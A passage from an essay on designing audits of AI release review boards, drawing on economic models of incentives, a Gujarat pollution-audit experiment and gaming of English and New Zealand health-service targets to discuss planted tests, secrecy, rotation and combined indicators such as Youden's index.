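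The estimate assumes that the two teams miss problems independently. If both find the easy problems and miss the hard ones, their findings overlap too much and the estimate overstates the catch rate. Even so, the organization can't easily raise the estimate by making its own reviewers write more objections, because extra objections only help if the other team also finds them.

The experiment in Gujarat suggests how to arrange such a review. Somebody other than the developer would choose the outside evaluator and pay them a fixed fee from a common fund, and a different team would repeat some of the evaluator's tests without notice. The analogy is imperfect because honest experts can disagree about the same safety argument, whereas a technician can return to the same chimney and measure the gas again. Repeating a test is closer to what the technicians did than rereading a file is. Far fewer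 people can also evaluate a frontier model than can measure air pollution, and some of those evaluators have worked for the developers.

After-the-fact audits can compare an approval decision with some of its results. A bank can compare a model's forecasts with its losses within a year. An AI developer can compare its safety case with what users did with the model, but serious incidents are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the model is safe. These audits also cover only the models the board approved, so they can't show how a wrongly refused model would have behaved.

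### Secrecy and rotation

Surprise has a drawback as well as a benefit. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a worker who knows better than her employer which of two tasks is easier for her. If the employer announces how much each task counts, she concentrates on the easy one. The employer can instead commit to a later coin toss to decide which task counts for more. A worker who dislikes risk then divides her effort more evenly, to be safe either way.

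Keeping the rules secret also exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to pay her for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that announcing the rules is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which tasks are easier for her, if she isn't risk-averse enough to balance her work across tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need that balance. The conditions for secrecy seem to hold fairly well for a release board. Members know which parts of a review they find easy, they care about their reputations, and a review that covers hacking thoroughly but ignores biological weapons isn't much use.

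Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the overseers. Gujarat's arrangement was a good compromise because everyone knew that technicians would repeat 20% of the readings, but nobody knew which. A developer could likewise publish how often it plants errors, but keep the dates and the errors secret until it publishes the results.

A common recommendation is to rotate reviewers who have grown too comfortable. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who lied risked losing their license. Neither safeguard prevented the false reports, presumably because the next auditor would also depend on the plant for payment. So rotation seems unlikely to help much if the new reviewer has the same incentives as the old one. It can still help with fatigue, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend it,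 and rotating airport testers makes them harder to recognize. A release board has a particular reason to be cautious about rotation, because a new member may need months to understand the evidence.

### Combining indicators

If one indicator is easy to game, an organization may try to use many. Bevan and Hood studied the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government gave each hospital trust a public rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argue that serious gaming will occur with either a few good indicators or a larger set of poor ones. Ederer and colleagues describe American law schools that raised their place in a magazine's ranking by cutting full-time places to improve their average admission scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates. The ranking formula was public, and each school could work on one component at a time.

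Combining indicators works better if gaming one of them makes another worse. The simplest example is Youden's index, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The careful board described at the start scores 79 points (80 minus 1). After it meets the 10% quota by refusing more sound work, it scores about 74. A board that refuses at random scores zero on average, however many submissions it refuses, and decoys don't raise the score because they aren't part of the test. However, measuring false alarms requires submissions that everyone agrees are sound, and nobody may be sure of that for a frontier model. Unaltered sections of a file with planted errors could substitute for them.

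With both rates in hand, the rejection rate becomes useful again. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

If a board has an 80% catch rate, a 1% false-alarm rate and a 4.95% rejection rate, then 5% of the submissions it receives are flawed. If the rejection rate then doubles while the planted tests show no change in the other two rates, either the submissions have got worse or someone has started adding decoys. An auditor would then know to examine the rejected submissions. With only a few releases a year, these estimates would be too rough to use, so the method suits code review or permission prompts better than release decisions.

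### Is a gameable indicator better than none?

The English health service also provides the best argument for using an imperfect target. LSE, where Bevan worked, quotes the health writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the targets worked, because waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* compares the countries of the UK. They all adopted a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but measured their ambulance services under different systems. The paper also reports evidence of gaming in England. Patients might reasonably accept some manipulated figures in exchange for a faster ambulance service.

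Hospitals did reduce waiting times, but this worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to be readmitted, according to research by Graham Cookson summarized in OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. In 2009, New Zealand set a target that emergency departments should admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines how hospitals gamed it. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020), a comment on that research, argues that governments impose such targets because they don't trust professionals, and that the targets may have reduced trust further.

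According to Bevan and Hood, a government that sees a hospital meet its targets can't tell which of four things has happened. The hospital may be doing well at everything. It may have improved what the government measures and neglected the rest. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, as when family doctors who had to see patients within 48 hours stopped taking bookings more than two days ahead. Or it may have falsified the data. A regulator that receives perfect checklists from an AI developer would be in the same position.

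Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so even a hospital that cares only about its waiting-time target does some good if it treats people sooner. Most indicators for reviews don't measure something people want in itself. For example, the public gains nothing if a board raises its refusal rate in the easiest way. A surgical checklist is somewhere in between, because staff who read it aloud only to satisfy an observer still tell each other the patient's name.

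The claim that a gameable indicator is better than none is fairly convincing for a planted test or a spoken checklist, and unconvincing for a rejection quota. A rejection rate is still worth collecting if nobody is rewarded or penalized for it. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which give a reading, and those that work like tin openers, which only give a reason to look inside. If a board has never refused anything, someone should read its files, but they may find that the models were sound.
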